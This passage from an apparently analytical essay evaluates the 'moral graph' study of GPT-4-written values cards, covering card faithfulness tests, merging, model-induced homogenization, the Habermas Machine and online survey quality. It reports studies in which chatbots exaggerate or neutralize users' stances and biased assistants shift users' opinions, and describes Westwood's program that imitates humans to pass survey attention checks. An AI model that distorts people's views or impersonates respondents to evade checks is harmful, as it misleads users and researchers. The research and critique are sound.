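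Separate readers, who weren't told that AI might be involved, then rated the paragraphs on 100-point scales. The same participants seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the chatbot's version than in their own. Most participants said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views look more extreme. But in a follow-up study, warning people about such distortions didn't detectably change how often they edited the chatbot's paragraph or preferred it.

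A participant's own paragraph isn't a perfect standard either. Someone with firm opinions may write hesitantly, and the chatbot's version may then be closer to what she thinks. But another of the team's experiments suggests that people can like the chatbot's version less when it is more accurate. Röttger and colleagues had software choose, from several drafts, the one whose stance it predicted would seem closest to that of the participant's own writing. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people also preferred the chatbot's version less often (48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%), probably because the chosen drafts seemed less clear and confident. A team that revises its cards to make participants like them better could therefore make them less accurate.

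Models may also make people sound more neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied on it heavily. This comparison is limited because a language model classified the essays and participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who worked without a chatbot, but felt that the essays were much less in their own voice, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the writing sounded like them.

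In the largest study of whether people feel represented by model summaries, participants judged summaries of other people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten topics, such as tariffs and tipping, and had five language models produce 750 summaries from them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one topic and then judged one of these summaries, including how well it reflected their perspective. The results show whether people can find their own view in a summary of others' opinions, which matters to a government that wants to consult the public, but not whether a model can restate one person's words accurately.

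The study also found that summaries represented unusual opinions less well. Opinions on tariffs scored up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they came from people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them. The gap was about 0.02 for opinions on how AI had changed their lives. These scores came from a model trained on human judgments, and they correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings of how well a summary represented them. We therefore can't tell whether people with unusual opinions would have felt less represented. Many of them had written hesitantly, saying for instance that they needed more data before judging the tariffs, and the researchers think this made their opinions easier to miss when summarizing. A values card could also lose hesitation, since its format has no obvious place for "I'm not sure".

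### How to test whether a card is faithful

The simplest control is to show some participants a passage of their own words instead of a card and ask the same approval question. If, for example, 91% approved of their own words and 89% approved of their cards, the cards would be scoring about as high as they can on that question. Verbatim passages can be rambling and contradictory, but none of the wording comes from a model.

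Researchers could also compare the card with a neutral paraphrase, which keeps a person's claims, conditions and strength of feeling and adds nothing. A paraphrase that replaced "the Bible" with "religious texts" would not be neutral, because it changes the person's claim. To check a paraphrase, two coders would read the interview alongside several restatements in random order, without knowing which was the paraphrase and which was the card. They would mark every claim and condition as kept, changed or missing, and note anything new.

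People would have to do at least some of the coding. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the correlations between ordinary language models and human judges never exceeded 0.4. Asking the model to be faithful may not be enough either. Röttger and colleagues' added instruction to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration.

Another control is to offer a choice between two restatements. The woman in the interview could have seen "Religious Adherence" and "Obeying God's Law", equally polished and in random order, and said which was closer to what she meant, or that neither was. A habit of saying yes wouldn't favor either one.

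The most direct test of the Forer effect is a foil card, a card written for somebody else. Suppose researchers randomly divide 500 participants into two groups of 250. They show one group their own cards and the other group strangers' cards, tell everyone that the card came from their own interview, and explain the deception afterwards. If 89% accept their own card and 80% accept a stranger's, only 9 percentage points of the approval depend on whose card it is. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 3 to 15 points.

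The result looks worse for the 20% of people who would reject a stranger's card. If everyone who would accept a stranger's card would also accept their own, the 9-point difference comes entirely from this 20%, and only 45% of them (9/20) accept the card that GPT-4 wrote for them.

Not all of the 80% would be mistaken, because two people can share a value and a broad card can fit them both. The test therefore measures how specific the cards are as well as how accurate. Researchers could separate these by using different foils. They could use a card from someone with the opposite opinion to test whether participants notice a large mismatch, and the participant's own card with one condition removed to test whether they notice a small one.

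The 80% figure may be too pessimistic. Participants selected only about 38% of the cards on the screen that showed six. If they had accepted strangers' cards as their own at the same rate, 51 of the 89 points would depend on whose card it was. But they were choosing from a set and judging whether a card suited a situation, and it is easier to pass over one of six cards than to tell an interviewer that she has misunderstood you.

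### Do people know their values better after the interview?

Klingefjord and colleagues would probably object to treating a participant's first words as the standard. They report that participants said the process gave them a better idea of what was important to them. On this view, a good card should differ from the opening message. Someone who starts with a slogan may discover during the conversation that she cares about something else, and a card that repeated the slogan would then represent her less accurately.

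This reply is reasonable and may be right about many participants, but it doesn't justify the "Religious Adherence" card. Even if the interview clarified the woman's values, GPT-4's card leaves out the clearest thing she added, which was that her advice held only for Christians.

A person can also feel clearer because somebody has influenced her. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant affected the opinions in their posts. It also affected the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

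*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, extended this to other questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift, and the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

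One explanation is what *Reactive Writers* (2026) calls reactive writing, in which people evaluate and build on the model's text instead of starting from their own ideas. The abortion interview has moments like this. GPT-4 was the first to mention "new possibilities" and feeling "confident" and "aligned", and the woman built her answers around its words.

In the experiments, researchers deliberately biased the assistants. Nobody told GPT-4 to take a side on abortion, but it did steer people away from rules and towards what they pay attention to. This might change how a person describes her values without changing her opinion on abortion.

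Researchers could learn more by asking participants the same question again some weeks later, without showing them their cards. Blind coders could then judge whether the new answers were closer to the card or to the opening message. If people went back to their opening message, the card probably reflected the conversation more than the person. Answers that stayed close to the card would show that the change lasted, but they wouldn't rule out persuasion, since its effects can also last.

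To test whether an interview uncovers people's values or shapes them, researchers could randomly assign people to two interviewers, one that asks mostly about personal growth and one that asks mostly about duty. If people already held the values on their cards, the two groups should end up with similar cards. If the first group's cards are mostly about growth and the second's mostly about duty, the values came at least partly from the interviewer. A third group could spend the same 15 minutes writing about the question on their own, which would show how much of the clarity comes from stopping to think.

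## How rewording can make different values look the same

Two people can each accept a card as a description of their values and still differ more than their cards do. Suppose one parent wants children to obey, another wants them to question everything, and each approves a card about raising capable adults. Each parent is right that her card fits, but anyone who compares the two cards will think the parents agree. Asking each parent whether her card fits can't reveal this problem, because the problem only shows up when someone compares the parents with each other.

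### Abstraction, house style and merging

Abstraction hides a difference by describing both sides in more general terms. Suppose one person writes, "Never help with an abortion, because it kills a child," and another writes, "Never talk a woman out of an abortion, because it's her body." A model could restate both rules as "Care about the wellbeing of everyone affected." Both people could sincerely accept that sentence and still have their original disagreement, which is about whether "everyone" includes the foetus.

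Klingefjord and colleagues give a similar example in a table that contrasts rules with values. Beside the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" they list criteria from real participants, including whether ChatGPT can help a person find "people in their life with more wisdom and life experience". A secular reader thinking of her grandmother could happily accept that criterion and still reject the rule, which is about obeying a religious leader rather than consulting someone wise.

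The woman in the abortion interview began with God's command not to kill. On her card, this became a call for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasizes a person's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Each version rules out less than the one before and is acceptable to more people.

Describing values in general terms is often harmless. Two parents who argue about bedtimes may both want a rested child, and once they notice this they can find out which bedtime works. A general description helps when people disagree only about the means, but it hides their disagreement when they differ over what the general words cover.

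A shared house style affects only the wording of the cards, on which every line starts with a capitalised noun such as MOMENTS or OPPORTUNITIES. Suppose a farmer wants his son to learn to work through boredom, and a teacher wants her pupils to find something they love. Their cards might include "OPPORTUNITIES to build lasting motivation" and "OPPORTUNITIES to awaken lasting motivation". A tired participant could mistake these for duplicates, and so could software that compares texts.

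Merging records similar cards as the same value. If the software matches the teacher's card to the farmer's, it shows her the farmer's card, and once she accepts it, the data show both people holding that value.

### How 500 people came to have 85 values

An appendix to the 2024 paper describes the merging rules. The software kept a pool of cards, which started empty. After each interview, it generated a new card. Before showing it to the participant, the software searched the pool for similar cards by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A prompted model then judged whether any of the similar cards expressed the same value as the new card. If one did, the participant saw that card instead. Otherwise, the software added the new card to the pool.

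The model could merge two cards only if it judged that all of these conditions held:

- People following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- The owner of one card would feel that the other fully captured what she cares about.
- The cards were about equally detailed.
- The owners would call any difference between the cards an oversight, and agree to correct both.

Two people who meet these conditions share a value by almost any standard. However, the model was guessing how the owners would react. The rules include no step for asking the owner of the earlier card, and the later participant saw only one card, so she couldn't compare the two.

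Eighty-five cards is a small number for such strict rules. About 485 people completed a card, and a card was added to the pool only if it matched nothing already there. If the 85 cards are the whole pool, then at most 85 people saw a card written for them, and about 400, or four in five, saw one that the software had first written for somebody else. The woman in the abortion interview may have been among those 400, but the transcript doesn't show where "Religious Adherence" came from.

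Americans who answer these three questions may share a few dozen values on each, down to the details. But the interviewer may also have kept steering people towards similar cards, or the model may have merged cards more freely than its instructions allowed. Some variety remained, since the 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion covered 20 different cards, and the most common card accounted for only 22% of the conversations.

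Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of users felt their merged card represented them well, and they think they could raise this to 99%. It isn't clear when they asked, because they write in one part of the appendix that they checked "after the process" and in another that participants rated the card immediately. The appendix also doesn't give the number of people who answered.

The figure could mean that the merging was sound, or that the cards suit almost anyone. Let *m* be the share of merges that were sound, and *u* the share of people who would accept a wrong card. If 98% of people accept a sound merge, then:

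0.95 = 0.98m + u(1 − m)

| People who would accept a wrong card | Merges that were sound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 92% | 50% |

The 95% figure is strong evidence for the merging if people rarely accept a wrong card, but if nine in ten would accept one, more than a third of the merges could be mistaken. Researchers could measure this acceptance rate, *u*, with the foil cards that test approval of a single card.

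### Cards that suited every question equally well

On the screen of six cards, participants picked cards from their own scenario and cards from the other two at almost the same rate (38.2% and 38.3%). This could mean either that the cards generalise or that they are too broad. A value can be general and still distinctive, such as "Tell people the truth even if it hurts", which applies to abortion, homework and riots but which plenty of people would reject. Hardly anyone would object to "Help the user reflect", which also suits all three scenarios.

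The match is hard to interpret because of how the software chose the six cards. According to a footnote, it took the 12 cards that had won the highest share of votes when shown and the 12 newest, ranked them by closeness to the participant's own card, and showed her the top six. A parent was therefore unlikely to see a typical card about the January 6th rioters, because the software showed her the ones that most resembled her own card about homework. This method would make the two rates similar even if most cards were useless outside their own scenario, so the match is weak evidence for either generality or vagueness.

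A 38% rate means people picked an average of 2.3 cards out of six. Many people may pick two or three from a screen of six whatever the cards say, so the low rates aren't conclusive either.

A better version would show each participant six random cards and ask which question each card came from. Guessing would be right a third of the time. If people could usually name the right question and still picked cards from other scenarios just as often, the cards would have specific content that carries over to those scenarios. If they did no better than guessing, the cards would be too general to show which question they had answered.

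### Do language models narrow what people write?

Language models often make people's writing more alike, but the evidence is stronger for style than for substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, by Padmakumar and He, people who wrote argumentative essays with a model's help produced less varied essays as a group. In another, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar. In a third, of 880,000 texts, models made the writing simpler and more uniform but left its core content unchanged. If values cards are like those texts, a shared style may do little harm.

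*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes another study, which measured ideas rather than style. Across 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. But most such studies compare text written entirely by a model with text written entirely by people, whereas in a values card the model puts a person's material into words.

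The experiment by Röttger and colleagues is closer to that situation, because British adults gave the chatbot their own opinions. The 10,017 readers rated the chatbot's paragraphs as more alike than the participants' own on 22 of 29 qualities. For example, the standard deviation of how confident the writers seemed fell from 24.1 points to 20.5. Most of this narrowing came from the writers who had seemed least confident, who gained about 18 points, while those who had seemed most confident gained fewer than 3. If cards work the same way, someone who is torn about abortion and someone who is certain could sound equally sure.

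However, the chatbot made people's political stances look more extreme rather than blurring them. Its task included conveying a stance, whereas GPT-4 had instructions to look beneath slogans and rules. If the cards lost people's stances, those instructions are a more likely cause than any general tendency of language models.

To study how revision changes meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues plotted embeddings of the 86 student essays before and after editing. Students who revised their own essays made small changes in many directions, but the models made large changes in roughly the same direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. The edited essays ended up in a region of the plot where no human essay had been. The paper also reports that they were less diverse. The common shift alone wouldn't show this, because moving every point by the same distance in the same direction leaves the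 gaps between them unchanged. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so some of the change may be only in tone.

People can also pick up a common vocabulary from a model when they aren't giving opinions. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants paired off at random for 40 rounds and described the same abstract shape. When one group member in eight was a language model, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in all-human groups. Moral graph participants didn't talk to each other, but they all talked to GPT-4, so some of their shared wording may have come from it.

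### Statements written to win agreement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that a whole group will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Typically, five people each wrote a paragraph about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system ran a simulated election to choose which ones to show the group. Members ranked those and criticized the winner, and the system produced revised statements for another vote. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes, the system infers people's preferences over the candidate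 statements instead of asking for them. It therefore screens most of the wording for predicted popularity before anyone reads it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. These mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. Tessler and colleagues also asked people, before and after, whether they agreed with a plain position such as "Taxes are too high". They measured a group's unity as the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison set of 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and the score didn't change.

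So the machine probably did bring people closer on the issues. The effect may not depend on a language model, because opinions converged about as much in rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

The same data show that people can accept a common text without agreeing. After 66.6% of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view best, and after 60.3% they said that their view hadn't changed. These add up to 126.9%, so participants said both in at least 26.9% of cases. They reported no change of view, but thought a text written for five people expressed it better than their own paragraph did. The model may have put their view well, or the statement may have been broad enough to include it. More than 60% of the groups still weren't unanimous about the plain position. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement as the outcome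 of a fair process, "a form of 'settled disagreement'", and not because it matches their own view.

The moral graph study did not ask participants for a plain position, such as whether ChatGPT should discourage the girl from having an abortion, both before and after they took part. Their answers would have shown whether people who accepted the same card had come to agree about anything else.

Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. Minority opinions also had a fair influence on the text. Where 29% of members were in the minority, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and about 36% in the revised one. By contrast, the summaries in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* represented unusual opinions less well. One possible reason for the difference is that dissenters could criticise the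 machine's first draft.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that seeking endorsement from many people at once might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among the tables. Participants could check the statement at every level, but each level would favour wording that more people can accept, so the final statement could still be bland.

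Critics have mostly questioned the goal of seeking agreement, and their objections apply even if the measurements are right. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy.

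### Groups made entirely of models

Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for participants. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether such groups agree as often as people do. The study tested only simulated participants on a logic puzzle, so it doesn't show that a model makes real people agree about values.

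Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed a puzzle about which of four cards you must turn over to test a rule, and created a model agent for each person that started from that person's answer before the discussion. Of the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51.1% ended with all members giving the same answer. The matching agent groups did so 85.2% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Much of the agents' agreement was mistaken. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the agents couldn't rely on a memorised solution, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

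Shao also ran a version with the original puzzle in which the agents couldn't see each other's messages. Only 31% of the chat groups then agreed, but 91% of the reasoning groups still did. Since the agents couldn't have persuaded one another, they agreed because they were copies of the same model, perhaps helped by knowing the solution. Agreement in the larger, "synthetic" moral graph that the Meaning Alignment Institute had in progress could also come from using the same model, if its copies supply both the values and the votes.

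### Are cards more specific than public rules?

Klingefjord and colleagues also worry about vague agreement. They write that values should be "specific enough so the idea of being shared isn't vacuous", and argue that cards do better on this than the main alternative, Collective Constitutional AI. In that 2023 project, which one of the study's Pol.is groups repeated, Anthropic trained a model on the public rules with the broadest support. The approved statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing."

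The criticism of those statements is fair, because people with very different values can agree that an AI should do the right thing. A card with four items gives a chatbot much more guidance, and the format can preserve fine distinctions, as the researchers' separate cards for different kinds of honesty show.

Their comparison controlled for population, because the Pol.is groups came from samples equivalent to the moral graph's. It also controlled for topic in the group that discussed abortion, which started from 25 opening messages from the interviews. But the participants then answered questions about whether the process was legitimate, and nobody rated whether the cards or the Pol.is statements were more specific.

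The evidence for specificity is an example. One of the researchers chatted with GPT-4 about a child who didn't want to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 used the cards to choose its replies. For comparison, the paper prints a similar conversation in which Claude 2.1 picked the most relevant principle from its constitution, the list of principles that guides its training. The two conversations used different models, the researchers chose the example, and no independent judge compared the results. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the principles came from Anthropic's own constitution or from the public one.

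A specific text can also fit people who disagree. The card "Religious Adherence" lists four things for ChatGPT to attend to, but it would suit both a Catholic who opposes abortion and a Methodist who accepts it. Cards may give a chatbot more detail than Pol.is statements do and still leave out what the participants disagreed about.

### Testing whether cards still tell people apart

Researchers could test this with blind readers, as Röttger and colleagues did. Suppose they take 100 participants who opened by opposing abortion and 100 who opened by defending a woman's right to choose. Readers see either a participant's opening message, a card-length summary of the interview written by a person, or the card itself, and guess which side the participant was on. If they are right 90% of the time with the messages, 85% with the summaries and 55% with the cards, then shortening the text removed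 little information about the participant's side, and GPT-4's rewriting removed much more. With 200 cards, 55% is not distinguishable from guessing, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%.

The same team could count how many new ideas each additional interview and each additional card adds, as in the study of admissions essays. If the interviews kept adding new ideas long after the cards had stopped, the card format or the merging was discarding ideas.

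Researchers should also check whether the 85 values depend on the model and the prompt. They could have another model sort the original, unmerged cards, and they could rerun the software's merging with the participants in a different order, since the first cards in the pool determine what later ones can match. Human coders should sort the cards too, because several models could agree and still share a bias. Röttger and colleagues found that three companies' models distorted writing in mostly the same directions.

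In this comparison, even two unrelated sortings would seem to agree, because both keep most people apart. If 485 people are spread evenly over 85 cards, only about 1% of all possible pairs of people share a card. A second sorting that formed equally large groups at random would match the first on about 98% of pairs. A more useful measure is the share of pairs merged by the first model that the second also merged.

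The blind-reader test also has a limit, because Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that a position on abortion isn't a value by their definition, so a card ought to conceal a person's side. Researchers can address this by asking people who share a card to choose between two replies to the Christian girl, one that gives her the number of a clinic and one that urges her to keep the baby. If 60% of all participants prefer the first, two people picked at random will make the same choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The card captures something that guides people's choices if two people who share it agree 80% of the time, but almost nothing relevant to this choice if they agree 54% of the time.

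The Meaning Alignment Institute never expected everyone to want the same reply, so some disagreement would remain even with a good card. But its researchers also plan to train a chatbot by rating how well its replies follow the winning card. If people who share that card choose opposite replies, and each thinks their choice follows from it, the card doesn't determine which reply the chatbot should give. The rater, whether a person or another model, would then decide the question the participants disagreed about.

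## Who answers: paid online participants and representative samples

Klingefjord and colleagues call their 500 paid Prolific participants a representative sample because the group matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Even with accurate cards and neutral questions, the results would describe Americans in general only if people on Prolific think about values much as other Americans do.

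### How a matched sample can still mislead

In a probability sample, researchers choose at random whom to invite. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, picks households at random from national address databases and writes to them by post, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Many people ignore such letters, so the sample is never perfect, but people can't volunteer to join it.

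Researchers draw a quota sample from people who have already volunteered for a paid panel, choosing enough men, women, Republicans and so on to match the population. The sample has the right proportion of Republicans, but it includes only Republicans who chose to join the panel.

Suppose 40% of Americans enjoy discussing their values with strangers and are four times as likely as everyone else to join a survey panel. They will make up 73% of the panel. If they are also readier to accept some change of values as wise, the panel will overstate how many Americans accept it.

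| | Share of population | Share of panel | Accept the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy discussing their values | 40% | 73% | 70% |
| Don't enjoy it | 60% | 27% | 35% |
| Everyone in the population | 100% | – | 49% |
| Everyone on the panel | – | 100% | 60% |

Just under half the population accepts the change, but six in ten panel members do. If people who enjoy such discussions are equally common in every age group, sex and party, matching the panel to the population on those traits won't reduce the error. The panel will also show a majority in each party accepting the change.

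The error is the difference between the two shares of talkative people (33 points) multiplied by the difference in how often talkative people and others accept the change (35%), or about 11 points. A trait therefore distorts the result only if it affects both who joins and what they think. Ease with technology surely affects who joins a website, but it may have little effect on whether they think curiosity is wiser than discipline. Education could plausibly affect both. The census records education, so researchers can correct for it by giving more weight to groups that the panel has too few of. They can't do the same for liking to talk about one's values, because no census records it. Liking such discussions could also lower agreement, since people who enjoy them may find more to object to.

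### Two errors that can hide each other

The selection of participants affects whose values are counted, and the quality of their responses affects what the answers mean. For example, a participant may answer yes because they agree or because they want to finish the survey. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, and can even make the result look worse.

This happened in a Pew study by Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. It surveyed 11,114 Americans from Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents, just after the 2024 presidential election. Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, which matched Harris's true share and was 2 points below Trump's. Mercer then removed people whose answers looked false, using three different methods, and Harris moved into a lead of 3, 6 or 7 points. The sincere respondents included too many Harris supporters.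 The insincere ones had concealed this by saying that they voted for Trump, perhaps because he had won. (In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, such people mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden.)

A representative sample reduces selection bias, but it doesn't correct for ordinary yes-saying or leading questions. If a tenth of Americans say yes to any survey question, about a tenth of a perfectly representative sample will too. Likewise, a story that sways most Americans will sway most of the sample. Hill and Roberts found yes-saying in samples from four suppliers, even after excluding people who failed attention checks.

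Random recruitment does protect against one source of false yes answers, which is people who take surveys only for the money.

### Saying yes to get paid

Anyone can join an opt-in panel and earn a small reward for each survey, so some people rush through as many as they can. Pew calls them bogus respondents. In its 2023 comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2% of respondents in probability panels. Many of the questions were about uncommon things, so hardly anyone who answered truthfully would have said yes that often.

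The 2024 survey was similar, with 7% saying yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. It also included four trap questions, to which a yes was almost certainly false. For instance, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had invented. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one trap question. After Mercer removed these respondents, the share who said yes to at least 10 of the 15 ordinary questions fell to 1%.

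Ordinary attention checks catch far fewer of these people. In an earlier study, Pew Research Center found that 93% of the opt-in respondents who approved of everything had passed one. They read well enough to get paid, then look for the positive answer. Pew Research Center (2020) reported that 78% of bogus respondents approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, his predecessor's health care law. Bogus responses distorted results most on questions that allowed a positive answer, and "Did this person become wiser?" is a question of that kind.

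Respondents who always say yes have little effect on a result when opinion is divided. If they make up 7% of a sample and everybody else splits evenly, the survey shows 53.5% agreement. They distort estimates of rare opinions far more. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* reports that very few young people denied the Holocaust when Pew put the question to its probability panel.

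Paid quotas can also attract people who falsely claim to belong to the group being sought. Bogus respondents often say they are young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers look for people in those groups. Some aren't in the country being surveyed. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes tracing apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted to make money from surveys.

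### Prolific and Mechanical Turk

Prolific probably has fewer people of this kind than Lucid, which supplied Pew's respondents. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin paid 250 people in the summer of 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes and pasted text to judge who had used a language model for the written answers. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers couldn't confirm their suspicions, but random error can't explain a gap that large.

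Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a larger study with the same ranking. The study's software flagged about 16% of 400 Mechanical Turk responses as possibly automated, and fewer than 1% of around 4,800 responses from twelve other companies. Prolific funded the study and built the software, and has not let outside researchers test it.

The moral graph task probably put off some careless people, because a 15-minute session with an interviewer that keeps asking follow-up questions offers little to someone who wants to finish many surveys quickly. But a careless participant who got through the interview could judge each of the three stories with a click.

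The order of the answers may have mattered at that point. On 13 questions with shuffled options, Mercer found that an answer was on average 7 points more popular when it came first, and still 3 points more popular among people who passed the trap questions. If the moral graph participants saw "yes" first, it had a small advantage even among people who were trying.

### Participants who ask a chatbot

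Participants can also use a language model to answer for them. The best evidence of how often this happens on Prolific comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the 712,930 study submissions these users made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions. Though 68% of them had used it at least once, the busiest 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

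*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a major platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. This figure is compatible with the lower results above, because many people can use language models occasionally while the typical study contains few such answers.

The records Sehgal and colleagues studied cover the months of the moral graph study, and the rate of chatbot help showed no trend over time. At 1%, about 5 of the 500 participants would have had help. The true number could be higher, because longer and better-paid tasks attracted more help, and people may have used other chatbots that the researchers couldn't see. If the rate was closer to Xu and Malkin's upper figure for Prolific, the number would be about 50. People don't use chatbots only to look up facts, since 55% of the submissions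 with help included a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference.

Model-written answers can create agreement because they come from the same source. Let *h* be the share of people who would say yes themselves, *m* the share of model answers that say yes, and *c* the share of participants who hand the question to a model. Then:

Observed agreement = (1 − c)h + cm

Suppose people split evenly on a question and a language model returns "yes" 95% of the time. If 1% of participants submit the model's answer instead of their own, agreement rises from 50% to 50.5%. If 10% do, it rises to 54.5%. The parties also seem closer together, because a Republican and a Democrat who paste in the same question will probably get much the same answer. If 10% of each party uses the model, a 40-point gap shrinks to 36 points.

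The effect on the cards could be larger. On average, fewer than six people shared each of the study's 85 values. If 20 participants had pasted similar answers into the interview, the software might have merged their cards, making the value the model tends to produce look unusually popular. If a participant then used ChatGPT to judge a transition story, GPT-4 might have been evaluating its own writing.

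Some evidence suggests that models give less varied answers than people do. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* says that the study with the 34% figure found model-written answers more alike than human ones, and Xu and Malkin add that the model-written answers were more positive. At the rates seen on Prolific, however, such answers would have changed the moral graph far less than the leading stories could have.

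### Automated respondents that pass the checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes a whole survey by itself, without a person copying and pasting. The program gives a language model an invented person's age, sex, education, income, party and state, along with the model's earlier answers. It also imitates a human's reading speed, mouse movements and typing errors.

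It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, so trap questions like Pew's probably wouldn't catch it. It also usually guessed what an experiment was about, and was right 85% and 96% of the time in two versions of one study. If it acted on its guesses, it would fit the "good subject" role better than most human participants, who often miss the hypothesis even when researchers state it.

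Westwood also gave the program a scale that measures how much people want society's institutions torn down. Across 300 invented people of different ages, parties and incomes, the average was 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model never endorsed two of the items, which Westwood attributes partly to its safety training. A researcher who mistook these for real people would report that Americans of every background reject chaos, when the agreement came largely from how a company had trained one model.

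The program's written answers about climate regulation varied in wording and differed by political party. A model that answers as a particular person can therefore preserve some disagreement that a participant would lose by pasting the question into a chatbot without describing herself.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a panel, where an account needs a credible history and the company watches for suspicious devices and patterns. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction between completing a survey and staying on a panel is a good one. It means that Westwood has shown what a program can do, but not how many such programs take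 surveys.

The count in the Prolific study suggests that very few responses were automated. Gordon, its lead author, told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because current chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Programs like Westwood's are also probably too recent to explain a result from 2023. Xu and Malkin still found no such programs among their participants in the summer of 2025. Anyone who repeats the moral graph study now would have more reason to check for them.

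### How a sample's make-up changes the amount of yes-saying

Some groups acquiesce more than others, so the mix of people in a sample affects how much acquiescence it contains. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among younger people and among strong conservatives and liberals. The link with education is uncertain.

The moral graph sample matched the population on age, which should have helped, and on political affiliation, though affiliation doesn't show how strongly people hold their views. Suppose 20% of people with strong views say yes to everything, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that 42% of the remaining people in each group sincerely accept a change of values. Measured agreement would then be 49.5% if 30% of the sample has strong views and 51.3% if 60% does. That difference is enough to add or remove an arrow when the vote is close, but it's small for such different samples.

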